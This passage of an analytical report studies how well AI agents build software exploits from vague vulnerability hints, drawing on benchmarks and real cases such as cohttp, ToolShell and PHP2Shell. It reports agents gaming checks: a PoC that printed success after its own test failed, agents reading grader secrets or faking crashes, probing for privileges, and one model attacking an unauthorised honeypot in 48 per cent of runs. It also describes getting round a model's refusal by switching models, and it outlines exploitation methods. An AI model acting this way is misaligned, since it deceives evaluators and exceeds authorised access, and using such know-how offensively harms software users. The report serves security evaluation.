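Without traces, the three models passed this check in 52 of 60 runs (87 per cent). The researchers then compared the code each accepted program had executed with the known location of the flaw. Only 22 of the 52 had reached the vulnerable code. The revised version of the paper, *PoC-Gym*, combines runs with and without traces. Of 338 runs, 116 passed the first check, and 65 of those reached the vulnerable code, covering 12 of the 20 flaws. The other 51 runs that passed (44 per cent) did not reach it.

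The 71.5 per cent figure is less clear because in the first version's abstract it covers both successful and failed PoCs, while in the discussion it covers only successful ones. If it refers to the 116 that passed, about 83 were invalid, and roughly half of the 65 that reached the vulnerable code still didn't exploit it. For the revised version, the researchers inspected by hand only the PoCs that had failed the location check. The 44 per cent figure is therefore safer to use, though probably too low, because a PoC can run vulnerable code without exploiting it.

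Many of the invalid PoCs produced the expected effect without exploiting the vulnerability. For a flaw in plexus-archiver, a library that unpacks archive files, the agent wrote its own unpacking routine with the same kind of mistake and attacked that instead. For a flaw in plexus-utils, the PoC created the expected file by calling a function in the ordinary way. Another PoC, for the Apache Dubbo framework, printed a success message even when its own test had failed.

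In the plexus-archiver case, the agent's instructions described what a successful path traversal attack looks like in general, but not the flaw in that library or its location, so the agent built something that fitted the description. About a quarter of the model-written instructions in the study were unrelated to the actual flaw. An agent working from a vague hint, such as a rumour, may therefore report more false successes than one with a full advisory, and a weak check would not reveal the difference.

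Gezgin and colleagues also re-examined FaultLine, an earlier system described by Nitin, Ray and Moghaddam (2025). FaultLine has a model trace how an attacker's input reaches the flaw, list the conditions the input must satisfy, and then write a test that demonstrates the flaw. It produced correct tests for 16 of 100 known flaws in Java, C and C++ projects. A general coding agent using the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so for nine. Both had $5 and 40 minutes per flaw.

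Those 16 tests had already passed a stricter check than PoC-Gym's. Nitin and colleagues required each test to run a function that the developers had changed in the fix, then read the test to check whether it carried out a real attack of the right class. Tests for 31 flaws ran a changed function, and the researchers rejected about half of these after reading them.

Gezgin and colleagues re-ran FaultLine's published tests on the 14 flaws that both studies used, and five passed the location check. PoC-Gym's best configuration passed on eight. The 71.5 per cent figure is for PoC-Gym's own output, so it does not mean that most of FaultLine's 16 successes were false.

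Invalid PoCs are also common outside experiments. GreyNoise's *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025) warned that AI-written exploits that look legitimate but fail under scrutiny were flooding public repositories. VulnCheck's *Death by 20k PoCs* (2026) describes how the security company reviews public exploit repositories one by one and how, after the "AI slop boom" of 2025, it began recording its reasons for rejecting them. The number of public PoCs for a flaw is therefore poor evidence that anyone can exploit it.

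### Details that the description leaves out

An agent can understand a description correctly and still fail because of a detail elsewhere in the program. One of FaultLine's test cases is a flaw in cron-utils, a library that reads schedules for repeated tasks. According to the public report, attackers can inject code through the text of a schedule. The general coding agent understood this, but its schedule had the wrong number of fields, so the library rejected the schedule before it reached the flawed code. The report doesn't mention the required number of fields, which FaultLine found by reading the source code.

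Official descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) describes a CVE entry that gives a threshold of 346 frames for triggering a flaw. GPT-4o used that number and failed. For another flaw, the CVE summary left out a requirement that appeared only in the linked references. A third PoC worked, but the automated test missed it because the evidence appeared only in diagnostic output, so weak tests can undercount working exploits as well as overcount them.

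With web applications, the missing detail is often about the environment. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 agents on three flaws, then tested the best three agents on 80 flaws. The agents did reasonably well on flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed on services that needed several components. Often their exploit code ran but didn't trigger the flaw. When the researchers gave the agents incomplete login information, performance fell by more than 33 per cent.

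Some of this difficulty affects researchers more than attackers. An attacker doesn't have to set up a vulnerable web service, because the target is already running. But the attacker may lack an account on it or not know how its owner configured it.

A ready-made environment doesn't remove the other difficulties. In *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which provided such environments, the best agent triggered 18 per cent of the real flaws it was tested on. Newer models do far better on its successor, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), which covers the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. OpenAI reports 79.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Both tests count triggering a flaw as a success, even if the agent doesn't build a working exploit.

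### Weak checks, memory and tricks

The simplest remedy for a weak check is to run each exploit on the fixed program as well, as CyberGym does. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, propose a stricter rule. The effect must appear on the vulnerable version, but not on the fixed version or when the vulnerable version receives a comparable harmless input. Running the exploit on the fixed version would expose the imitation of plexus-archiver, because an agent's own faulty routine works whichever version is installed. Testing a harmless input would expose cases where an ordinary function call created the file. PoC-Gym's definition of a task includes the fixed version, but its check ran only the vulnerable one.

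In *ExploitGym*, Wang and colleagues have an AI agent read the full record of each attempt that captures the flag and judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley object that AI judges are biased and can give different verdicts on the same work, so they use only fixed rules to judge attempts in *ExploitBench*.

Fixed rules also misjudge some exploits. Some browser flaws make the JavaScript engine generate wrong code without crashing, so a test that looks for crashes misses them. ExploitBench gives no credit for an exploit that works only some of the time, and it rejects some real exploits whose final action happens in the wrong part of the program. A rule that checks only whether the attacker's code ran doesn't show which flaw made that possible. During OpenAI's tests on recent V8 flaws, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

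A model may also score well because it remembers published exploits. ExploitGym's judge rejects attempts that reproduce a known public exploit. ExploitBench changes the memory layout between rounds, so an address copied from an old exploit fails. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, copied or guessed, and none earned credit. They don't claim that this rules out recall, because a model can remember a technique and work out the new addresses itself.

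Testing on flaws newer than the training data is a better control. GPT-6 Astra fell from 100 per cent on the original ExploitBench to 39.0 per cent on V8 flaws from June to August 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The scores may not be directly comparable, since the newer test focuses on running the attacker's own code, while ExploitBench also records partial progress. But Astra's score rose from about 1.3 times Sol's to seven times. The older test showed little of this difference, either because Sol remembered the older flaws or because they were easier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that earlier cybersecurity tests had missed a similar gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview because both models scored close to the maximum.

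An agent can also earn credit by tricking the test. In early prototypes of ExploitBench, an agent could read the grader's secrets from disk, or fake a crash by ending the program with the exit code a crash would produce. Lee and Brumley removed the functions that made this possible. When they audited the main runs, they found 19 cases of agents looking for the grader's settings or trying to gain extra privileges, and two attempts to write to forbidden folders. All of these failed.

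OpenAI tested for the same tendency with a version of ExploitGym that contains a honeypot, a tempting target that the agent isn't authorised to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Researchers can guard against this as Wijayadi and colleagues did, by isolating the target, generating a new secret for each run and reading the logs. They may still miss tricks they didn't anticipate.

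### From a trigger to a working exploit

Even when every check is sound, triggering a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. In the experiment with compiled programs, Codex recovered 88 per cent of the flaws but exploited only 20 per cent. ExploitBench shows where agents get stuck in between. They had the patch, and the table counts how many of the 41 V8 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one of three runs:

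| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained some control outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

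Kimi and GLM could trigger flaws but could rarely turn the resulting errors into something they could control. GPT-5.5, Opus and Gemini got further but almost never got past the sandbox. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on about half the flaws, and when it did, it usually finished the exploit. Its runs cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited.

Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models failed because of their reasoning ability, not the 300-turn limit, since failed runs didn't cluster at the limit. That isn't conclusive, because some agents stop early on their own. In a second set of runs, the researchers added reminders to submit partial work and keep going. GPT-5.5 then gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but still never ran its own code. Gemini fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.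 With OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.5 did build a complete exploit, but for only one flaw.

The researchers' expectations were also unreliable. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out an attack that Lee and the person who wrote the original exploit had privately discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

OpenAI's September 2026 figures show how quickly the limit moved:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
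|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

ExploitGym scores are lower even though the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. In the original test, Mythos Preview exploited about 21 per cent of the flaws in ordinary programs and V8 but 6 per cent of those in the kernel. GPT-5.5 exploited 11 per cent of the kernel flaws.

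Some of the remaining failures may involve flaws that cannot be exploited. Many of the kernel flaws are known to be exploitable because they come from the Google programme that pays for working exploits. Most of the flaws in ordinary programs come from fuzzing, which does not show whether a flaw can be exploited. The highest possible score on ExploitGym may therefore be well below 100 per cent.

### What open-weight models can do

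With OpenAI's default safety filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits in ExploitGym under the standard prompts because the filters blocked every attempt. An attacker can avoid such filters by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such models better at exploitation by changing the software around them. The system divides the work into three stages: understanding the flaw, gaining partial control of the program, and combining those gains into an exploit. A planner proposes up to three approaches, and separate agents try them at the same time. A controller accepts progress only with evidence from the running program. The agents share a record of what worked and what failed, and receive expert advice for the current stage.

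With the open model GLM-5.2, this system exploited 97.5 per cent of the 40 web flaws in CVE-Bench without descriptions and all of them with descriptions. If there were no grading errors, the description helped with only one flaw. Memory of these 2024 flaws may have raised the score, as it may have for GPT-5.3-Codex on the same benchmark. Still, the result suggests that a vague advisory provides little protection for web flaws of this kind.

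On ExploitGym, the system solved 79 of the 225 tasks it tried with GLM-5.2 and 157 of 485 with the newer GLM-5.3. General coding software had solved 39 and 130 tasks with the same models on the full benchmark. The system solved more tasks while attempting fewer, which is good evidence that it helped.

The success rates of 35 and 32 per cent are less certain, because the selected tasks may have been easier than the rest. The cost figures also cast doubt on them. At the reported $4.80 per case, 79 successes in 225 cases would be about 73 exploits per $1,000, but the paper reports 18.94, which would fit about 870 cases. If the system needed that many cases to produce 79 successes, its success rate with GLM-5.2 was closer to 9 per cent.

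### Adapting a finished exploit

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested whether an exploit still works when the target differs from the one it was built for, which ExploitBench doesn't test. PHP2Shell is the name for two critical flaws in PHP that became public in October 2026. Hacktron, a security company, gave five models a complete, working exploit for one server and asked them to make it work on another. The new target ran MediaWiki, the software Wikipedia uses, and received requests through a second server. Each model had its own copy of the target and could reach it only through web requests.

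| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded | 3h 28m | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | 6h 10m | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Worked locally, but not on the target | Over 20h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed at the first step | Over 18h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed at the first step | Over 20h | $4 |

The last three, which are open-weight models, couldn't adapt the exploit even though they had far more information than the most detailed advisory contains. The exploit depends on how PHP arranges its memory, which varies with the version, the settings and the surrounding software, and the agent can't inspect any of this directly. Syed and Khan likewise warn that evidence from one common way of running PHP doesn't automatically apply to another.

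Hacktron reports only one result per model, on one target. If all five models were equally capable, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two successes came from the two closed models. Hacktron says it saw the same pattern in internal tests on other difficult flaws, but gives no figures. The result for GLM 5.3 may depend on the software around it, since the same model solved 157 ExploitGym tasks in the DoGNAVY-Exploit system.

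A working exploit can still fail on a live target, as happened in a second, less controlled attempt. Someone had put a Bitcoin key on a vulnerable PHP server and invited people to steal it. Hacktron asked Mythos to adapt its existing exploits, and in just under two hours the model had one working on a nearly identical local copy. But other competitors kept crashing the real server, and the attack never completed there. Another competitor, who had broken in fairly early, won.

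For hard flaws like these, a model's lack of skill can prevent it from building a working exploit even when it has all the details. An attacker whose model can't adapt a finished exploit is unlikely to build one from a vague description. But this protection depends on which models attackers can use, since two models did what the others couldn't in only a few hours, at a cost of about $100 to $130. The protection also doesn't extend to simpler flaws. Hacktron considers finding and exploiting common web flaws "basically solved", even for open models.

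## Single cases of exploits rebuilt from hints

The case behind Madhavapeddy's claim fits Hacktron's view of common web flaws. The web library cohttp had a path traversal flaw much like Larkspur's. The case includes a burst of suspicious web requests and a test with an AI agent, but only the test started from a vague description.

### The cohttp flaw

One of cohttp's functions turns the address in a visitor's request into the path of a file on the server. It removed any steps that led out of the public folder, but it did this before it had fully decoded the address, so encoded versions of those steps survived. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), a copy of the OCaml team's advisory, lists every earlier release as affected and gives the dates of the report, the fix and the release:

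| August 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11th | The OCaml security team received a private report |
| 14th | The developers published a fix so that others could review it |
| About ten minutes later | Madhavapeddy's website received requests that tried the same kind of attack |
| 20th | The developers released the fixed version, 6.3.0, with the advisory |

The ten-minute figure comes from Madhavapeddy, who helped write the fix. In the passage Willison quotes, Madhavapeddy says this stage normally takes a few days and a release within a week or two is reasonable. He took the requests as a sign that automated systems monitor public repositories.

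Madhavapeddy also tried to build an exploit with his own agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. According to *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the model wrote an exploit in under a minute from only a vague description.

### Were the probes a reaction to the fix?

The requests to Madhavapeddy's website came after the fix was public but six days before users could install a release containing it. If attackers' agents sent them, they are evidence of how fast someone can work from a patch rather than from a rumour. tl;dr sec concludes that exploitation now comes before the patch, but these requests came after it.

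The timing may also be chance. Automated scanners constantly try path traversal on websites, and encoded paths are a standard variant. If a site receives one burst of such requests an hour on average, there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least one burst starts in a given ten minutes. At one burst a day, the chance is below 1 per cent. Server logs from the previous weeks would show which rate is closer to the real one, but neither Willison nor the newsletter reports any.

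Ten minutes is long enough for an attacker to have reacted to the fix. Spaceraccoon's system already watches repositories for security fixes, and Madhavapeddy's agent needed less than a minute to build the exploit. An attacker who had read the fix might also try its author's website first. But a general scanner not aimed at cohttp would send similar requests to the same site. A reaction to the fix would be more likely if other servers running cohttp received a burst of requests at the same time and unrelated servers didn't.

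### The exploit written in under a minute

The test with DeepSeek V4 Pro is better evidence about rumours, because the agent worked from a description. But Madhavapeddy had just fixed the flaw and could easily have chosen words that pointed to the right code without meaning to. The exact wording therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the agent could look up the public fix. The published summaries include neither detail.

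The flaw was also unusually easy to find from its class, because a path traversal flaw in cohttp can hardly be anywhere except in the code that turns requests into file paths. The advisory lists only four affected functions, all of which do this. By contrast, an agent told only of "a use-after-free in the Linux kernel" would have millions of lines to search.

Once an agent had found the mistake, it had little left to do, as with Larkspur's flaw. One well-formed request was enough.

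Nobody has reported testing DeepSeek's model on this code without a hint, but there is some evidence that an AI could find the flaw without one. Madhavapeddy wrote that the original report, which reached him through the trading firm Jane Street, came from work with Claude Fable. If DeepSeek's model could also have found the flaw by reading the code, the description may only have saved it time.

The missing comparison would be easy to run. The last vulnerable version, 6.2.2, is still public, and the original model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out before the advisory, so it can't have learned the answer from it. Researchers could cut off the model's web access and give it the code in separate runs with no hint, with a notice that a security release is coming, and with the words "path traversal". They should also give it version 6.3.0 with the same false rumour, to see how often it reports a flaw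 because someone told it to expect one.

The case supports only part of Madhavapeddy's claim, that a short description can be enough for a widely available model to exploit a simple flaw in open-source web code within minutes. One company's refusal to help didn't prevent the exploit. The case doesn't show that attackers have done this from a rumour alone, or that it would work on harder flaws.

The announcement of the fix may also help attackers find other flaws. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* warns that programs that use parts of a page's address to decide who may see it must first call a new function to clean up the address, because cohttp doesn't do so by default. Developers need this warning, but an attacker could use it to look for programs that still lack the call.

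### What other maintainers have seen

Willison cites Nick Craig-Wood's experience with rclone as confirmation of the problem. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, roughly 240 times the earlier rate. About three-quarters of the reports contained something worth investigating.

These figures are good evidence that people with AI tools now find many flaws, but the reporters apparently found them without a leak or rumour. Such independent discovery makes Madhavapeddy's practical worry more serious, because an embargo can't stop someone from finding a flaw on their own. It also weakens the claim that the rumour is what enables attackers to build the exploit.

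Craig-Wood considered merging security fixes straight into rclone's public code, mainly because holding a dozen of them back until the next release was so much work. For the moment he has kept them under embargo.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, described similar pressure in May 2026. In a passage quoted by Willison, he said that more than one security report was arriving a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was higher than ever. This too is evidence about how easily people find flaws, and doesn't show how much a hint helps in building an exploit.

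### Erlang's SSH library

In April 2025, Matthew Keeley of the security-testing firm ProDefense used AI to build a working exploit for a critical flaw in Erlang's SSH library. Erlang is a programming language, and SSH is the standard way to log in to another computer securely. Claburn reported in The Register that the work took Keeley an afternoon.

Keeley got the idea from a post by another security firm, Horizon3.ai, about how easy it was to develop an exploit for the flaw. The post didn't include the exploit code, but like a rumour, it told readers that an exploit existed and would take little effort to build. That gives an attacker more reason to try than a notice that only says a flaw exists, because it makes success look likely.

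The model got the technical details from the fix, which Erlang's developers had already published. It used the changed code to work out what had been wrong and how to exploit it. The case is therefore an early example of patch diffing with AI rather than an exploit built from a vague hint.

It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributed. Horizon3.ai had already found the flaw easy to exploit, so an experienced person might also have needed only an afternoon without AI. Keeley had to choose the target and work with the model until the exploit ran.

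### ToolShell

In May 2025, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa of Viettel Cyber Security demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's document-sharing program SharePoint at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. The attack, which Khoa named ToolShell, combined two flaws. One let an attacker get past the login, and the other let the attacker run code on the server through unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker can control.

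Microsoft released patches on 8 July. The same day, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft SharePoint ToolPane Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) identified the page with the login flaw and the part of the web request that SharePoint handled wrongly. This is more detail than most advisories give, and it comes close to locating the flaw in the code. Khoa added on 10 July that the attack needed only one request. On 14 July the security firm Code White announced that it had reproduced the attack and confirmed that one request was enough, but it released no code.

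The security researcher Soroush Dalili then worked on the login flaw with Google's Gemini, according to his account of 18 July, quoted in Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770* (2025). Gemini at first checked for the server's usual "OK" reply as the sign of success, when it should have checked for the reply sent to an unauthorised visitor. Dalili set a breakpoint, which pauses a program when it reaches a chosen line, so that a delay in the server's answer would show that an attempt had worked. Gemini then found the way past the login.

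Dalili's breakpoint may have mattered more than any detail in the advisory. Trying thousands of requests doesn't help an agent that can't tell which one worked. To set the breakpoint, Dalili needed control of a copy of SharePoint and some knowledge of how its login check behaved. A modern agent with its own debugger could set the same breakpoint, but it would first have to realise that it was misreading the server's replies.

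Gemini hadn't built a working exploit by then. Dalili's post listed the right parameters and the deserialization flaw as the next things to find. A team at the training company Immersive Labs also found that part difficult, even though they knew from published reports that the attack involved deserialization and some incomplete proofs of concept were available. They spent many days building several SharePoint servers with different versions, until someone published a module for the attack tool Metasploit. The team learned from its comments the connection they had been missing between SharePoint versions and methods of attack.

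Real attackers were already using the flaws. Tenable reports that Microsoft traced the first attempts to 7 July, the day before the patch and the advisory, so those attackers can't have worked from the advisory. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) describes a probable test on 17 July and a large, successful wave the next evening. The company scanned more than 23,000 SharePoint servers and found over 400 that attackers had broken into. It first believed the attackers had used unknown flaws, but corrected this after Dalili and others commented, because Microsoft had patched the flaws ten days earlier.

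Nothing in these accounts connects the attackers with AI. Code White reproduced the exploit six days after the patch, which shows how quickly specialists could rebuild it in 2025. In Dalili's case, a model helped with one part of that work when an expert supplied the test setup.

### phpIPAM

Eddie Zhang's 2026 test used no hint. It targeted phpIPAM, an open-source web program for tracking network addresses. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the flaw had no CVE record, advisory, public patch or write-up at the time. The models therefore couldn't have remembered it or looked it up.

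The flaw let users with access to phpIPAM's programming interface (API) make the server run any PHP file stored on it. MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), the CVE record published on 4 July, rates the flaw's severity as low (2.3 out of 10). An attacker needs an account, and the API is off by default.

In Zhang's tests, the code scanner Semgrep missed the flaw, and so did Strix, an autonomous agent for security testing, after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. The leading commercial models found it in only some runs. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, with simple software that made it review the program file by file. This took 120 million tokens.

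According to PentesterLab, almost every model recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file, so the local model wasn't necessarily better at recognising it. The agents that chose what to read sometimes never reached that file. A rumour that mentioned the API could have sent them to the right part of the program. The same rumour would mainly have saved tokens for the file-by-file system, which found the flaw anyway.

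This supports the reasoning in the Larkspur example, where naming the feature meant the search took much less work. But Zhang's test measured whether the models could identify the flaw, and the published summary doesn't report whether any of them exploited it. The test also covered only one flaw, which Zhang already knew about.

Zhang later ran the same system on myVesta, a control panel for web servers. Within eight hours it found a previously unknown flaw that let logged-in users run commands on the server, so an attacker with one good graphics card may not need a hint to find a flaw.

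### How the four cases compare

| Case | The hint | What else was available | What the person contributed | What the AI produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cohttp | A vague description | Source code, and a fix that became public on 14 August | A description written with knowledge of the flaw, and a change of model after a refusal | An exploit, in under a minute |
| Erlang SSH | A post about how easy the flaw was to exploit | Source code and the published fix | The choice of target, and an afternoon's work with the model | A working exploit |
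| ToolShell | An advisory with the faulty page and part of the request, and two posts about the attack | The patch, the compiled program and images attached to the posts | A test server and a reliable sign of success | A way past the login |
| phpIPAM | None | Source code | The software for the file-by-file review | The location of the flaw, with some of the approaches |

Of the four cases, the cohttp test comes closest to an exploit built from a rumour, though the agent may have had access to the fix. The Erlang and ToolShell cases both involved a published patch. The phpIPAM case is the best evidence of what agents can do during an embargo, because the agents had neither a patch nor a hint, but it ended before they built an exploit.

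### Which attempts people write about

People who get a working exploit from a hint are more likely to write about it than people whose agent fails, so published cases can overstate the success rate. Suppose 200 people try this and ten succeed. If nine of those ten write about it, and only two of the other 190 do, readers will see nine successes in 11 reports, a success rate of 82 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent.

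People also choose which flaws to try and which results to report. Keeley picked a flaw that experts had just described as easy. Madhavapeddy's test became news because it worked so quickly. Dalili posted after Gemini had found the login bypass, while the rest of the exploit was unfinished. These choices don't make the accounts false, but they mean nobody can combine the accounts into a success rate.

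Zhang's test is more informative because it includes the approaches that missed the flaw. A few other accounts also describe failures. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (August 2025) covered a bug hunt in which the AI repeatedly demonstrated a problem without noticing. The researcher, Romy, concluded that the model was creative at inventing attacks but terrible at analysing their results. Gemini had a similar difficulty with SharePoint until Dalili gave it a clearer signal. Some failed attempts may therefore contain an exploit that the agent overlooked.

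A successful project can also involve many failures. PentesterLab describes an automated bug hunter that Joseph Thacker and a colleague known as JD built over five months. It reportedly found 126 flaws. Companies had accepted or were still reviewing 77 of them, had closed 14 as harmless or irrelevant, and already knew about the other 35 from earlier reports. About 80 per cent of the raw findings were false before the pair added a second agent to disprove the first one's findings, and around 60 per cent were still false afterwards.

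The 35 duplicates, more than a quarter of the cases, were flaws that someone else had found first, though perhaps without AI. This suggests that relying on an embargo is risky.

Published cases can also leave out successes. Criminals have no reason to publish an exploit they built from a rumour, and security companies may keep theirs private until users have installed the fix. If any attackers have already used an agent to turn a rumour into a working exploit, their cases are probably among the least likely to become public. Microsoft could date the first ToolShell attempts, but the public accounts don't cover how those attackers learned of the flaws or what tools they used.

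## The PHP2Shell leak and the wp2shell release

In October 2026 a rumour about two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, became public before the patch did. These are the flaws whose finished exploit three open-weight models could not adapt in Hacktron's comparison. For about five hours, outsiders knew little more than that the flaws existed, what an attacker could achieve with them and roughly which versions they affected. Several companies' honeypots, which are decoy servers, recorded what attackers tried next. The leak is therefore the nearest thing to a natural experiment on rumours, an event that happens to change one condition much as a researcher would, although other conditions also changed within hours.

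### What the rumour revealed

The two CVE identifiers began circulating on forums and social media at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. No technical details leaked with them, according to the PHP Foundation's account, which Willison quotes. The best-known post came from petecooper, a Hacker News user. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, petecooper claimed that PHP would disclose two flaws on 22 October, and that both allowed remote code execution (running commands on someone else's server over the network), affected versions back to PHP 5, and had the maximum severity score of 10.0.

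petecooper later apologised and said a contact had wrongly told them there was no embargo. Other leaks were already circulating, as Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* points out. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, dates the first social media rumours to 19 October, so the experiment has no clean starting time.

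The post comes closest to an existence notice among the six levels of detail. It named the product and the effect, but not the class of flaw or the feature. Its claims about the flaw's age and severity could still help an agent. A flaw that goes back to PHP 5 must involve code or a design that has survived since then, so an agent could give less attention to newer features. The claimed score of 10.0 applies only to flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account or a victim's help. The true score was 9.2, but the flaw did meet those conditions.

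Well-known researchers soon added to the rumour. TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact following major PHP flaw* quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who said the problem was in the PHP core, which every PHP website relies on. Another company, watchTowr, confirmed that both flaws were real but withheld the technical details. After that, anyone using an agent to search PHP's source code could be sure there was a flaw to find.

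PHP's developers responded at 19:30 UTC with a notice that gave the release date, the number of flaws and their severity. The notice complied with the PHP Foundation's rules for such notices. The developers also brought the patch forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

### The hours before the patch

About half an hour after the notice, Calif, one of the security firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. Calif deleted it, but copies spread. The table combines the published times with the first attacks that different companies recorded:

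| Time (UTC) | What happened | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon honeypot received an apparent attempt to exploit the flaws | Nothing, because Amazon reported it only after the patch |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE identifiers spread | The product, the effect and a rough range of versions |
| 19:30 | PHP published its notice | Official confirmation and a release date |
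| About 20:00 | Calif published its video | That one tool worked against many applications, plus a few technical details |
| 21:57 | OffSeq's honeypots received a request shaped like an exploit | – |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon recorded the first of a series of attempts that day | – |
| 07:41 | The software company Chainguard published images containing the fix | The fix, in compiled form |
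| 08:36 | GreyNoise recorded its first related activity | – |
| 14:00 | PHP released the patch and the advisory | The changed code, the causes and partial protections |

None of these companies reported an attempt between 15:00 and 20:00, when the rumour was public but the video was not. Five hours is too short to show whether the rumour alone was too vague to produce an exploit. Wiz Research had much more to work with when it found one of the flaws on 19 August, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool. According to the timeline Willison reproduces, Wiz confirmed remote code execution against the website software Drupal the next day and against WordPress the day after that. If a specialist team needed about a day after finding the flaw, an attacker who still had to find it would be unlikely to finish in five hours.

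The request at 21:57 came about seven hours after the identifiers spread and two hours after the video, so it could be a quick reaction to the video or a slower one to the rumour. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) groups it with requests that put pressure on the server's memory, which fits one of the two flaws, but it may also have been an unrelated attempt to overload a server. The decoys could not be exploited, so OffSeq could not test whether the request would have worked.

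The video showed the tool running code on current versions of WordPress, MediaWiki, Drupal and several other programs. These programs are very different but all run on PHP, so a viewer could infer that the attack did not depend on a mistake in any one application. The PHP Foundation believes the video sped up the development of proof-of-concept exploits.

More information appeared before the patch. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* reports that an independent researcher published a PoC. A technical explanation was also circulating while users waited for the release, according to Root.cz's Czech news report *Vážné chyby v PHP umožňují vzdálené spuštění kódu, unikly před oznámením*. According to the explanation, the flaws were linked to the feature that tracks file upload progress, and PHP was using memory it had already freed. Ondřej Surý, who packages PHP for Debian, told Root.cz that the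 accompanying advice to switch the feature off made no sense and was probably an AI's mistake.

The explanation was at least partly right. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) includes the advisory, which recommends switching off the same feature as a partial protection against one of the flaws. The advisory describes that flaw as internal data that PHP keeps using after freeing the memory that holds it. So somebody had correctly named the feature and the type of mistake for one of the two flaws during the embargo.

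If an agent had worked this out from the leaked post alone, it would be strong evidence for Madhavapeddy's claim. But the report doesn't identify the source of the explanation, which may have come from someone who had seen the patch. The explanation also only identified the flaw. OffSeq recorded its first attempts through the upload feature at 16:21 UTC on 21 October, more than two hours after the advisory named the setting.

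### Chainguard's overnight search

The days before the leak provide better evidence about existence notices. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says the company found the same issue that night using its own tools and a leading AI model, which it simply asked to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Lorenc posted this account on 22 October, and Barnes (2026) summarises it in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.

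The hint revealed little more than the name of the product. PHP is a large and heavily studied program, and the flaw was much more obscure than the one in cohttp. If the account is accurate, a capable team needed only one night to identify the flaw from a notice that it existed.

Four things limit what this shows about the value of the hint.

Other teams had found the flaws without a rumour. Greig reports that OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same vulnerabilities as Calif during audits of PHP. Chainguard might also have found them without the hint if it had searched PHP that night, so the hint may only have given it a reason to look.

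Chainguard also seems to have found more than one candidate vulnerability. After receiving the full details on Saturday, it confirmed that, in Barnes's words, "some of its findings" matched the original report. Without those details, it would have had to work out which findings were real and which one the researcher had meant. An attacker may not care about matching the researcher's finding, since they could use any serious flaw in PHP.

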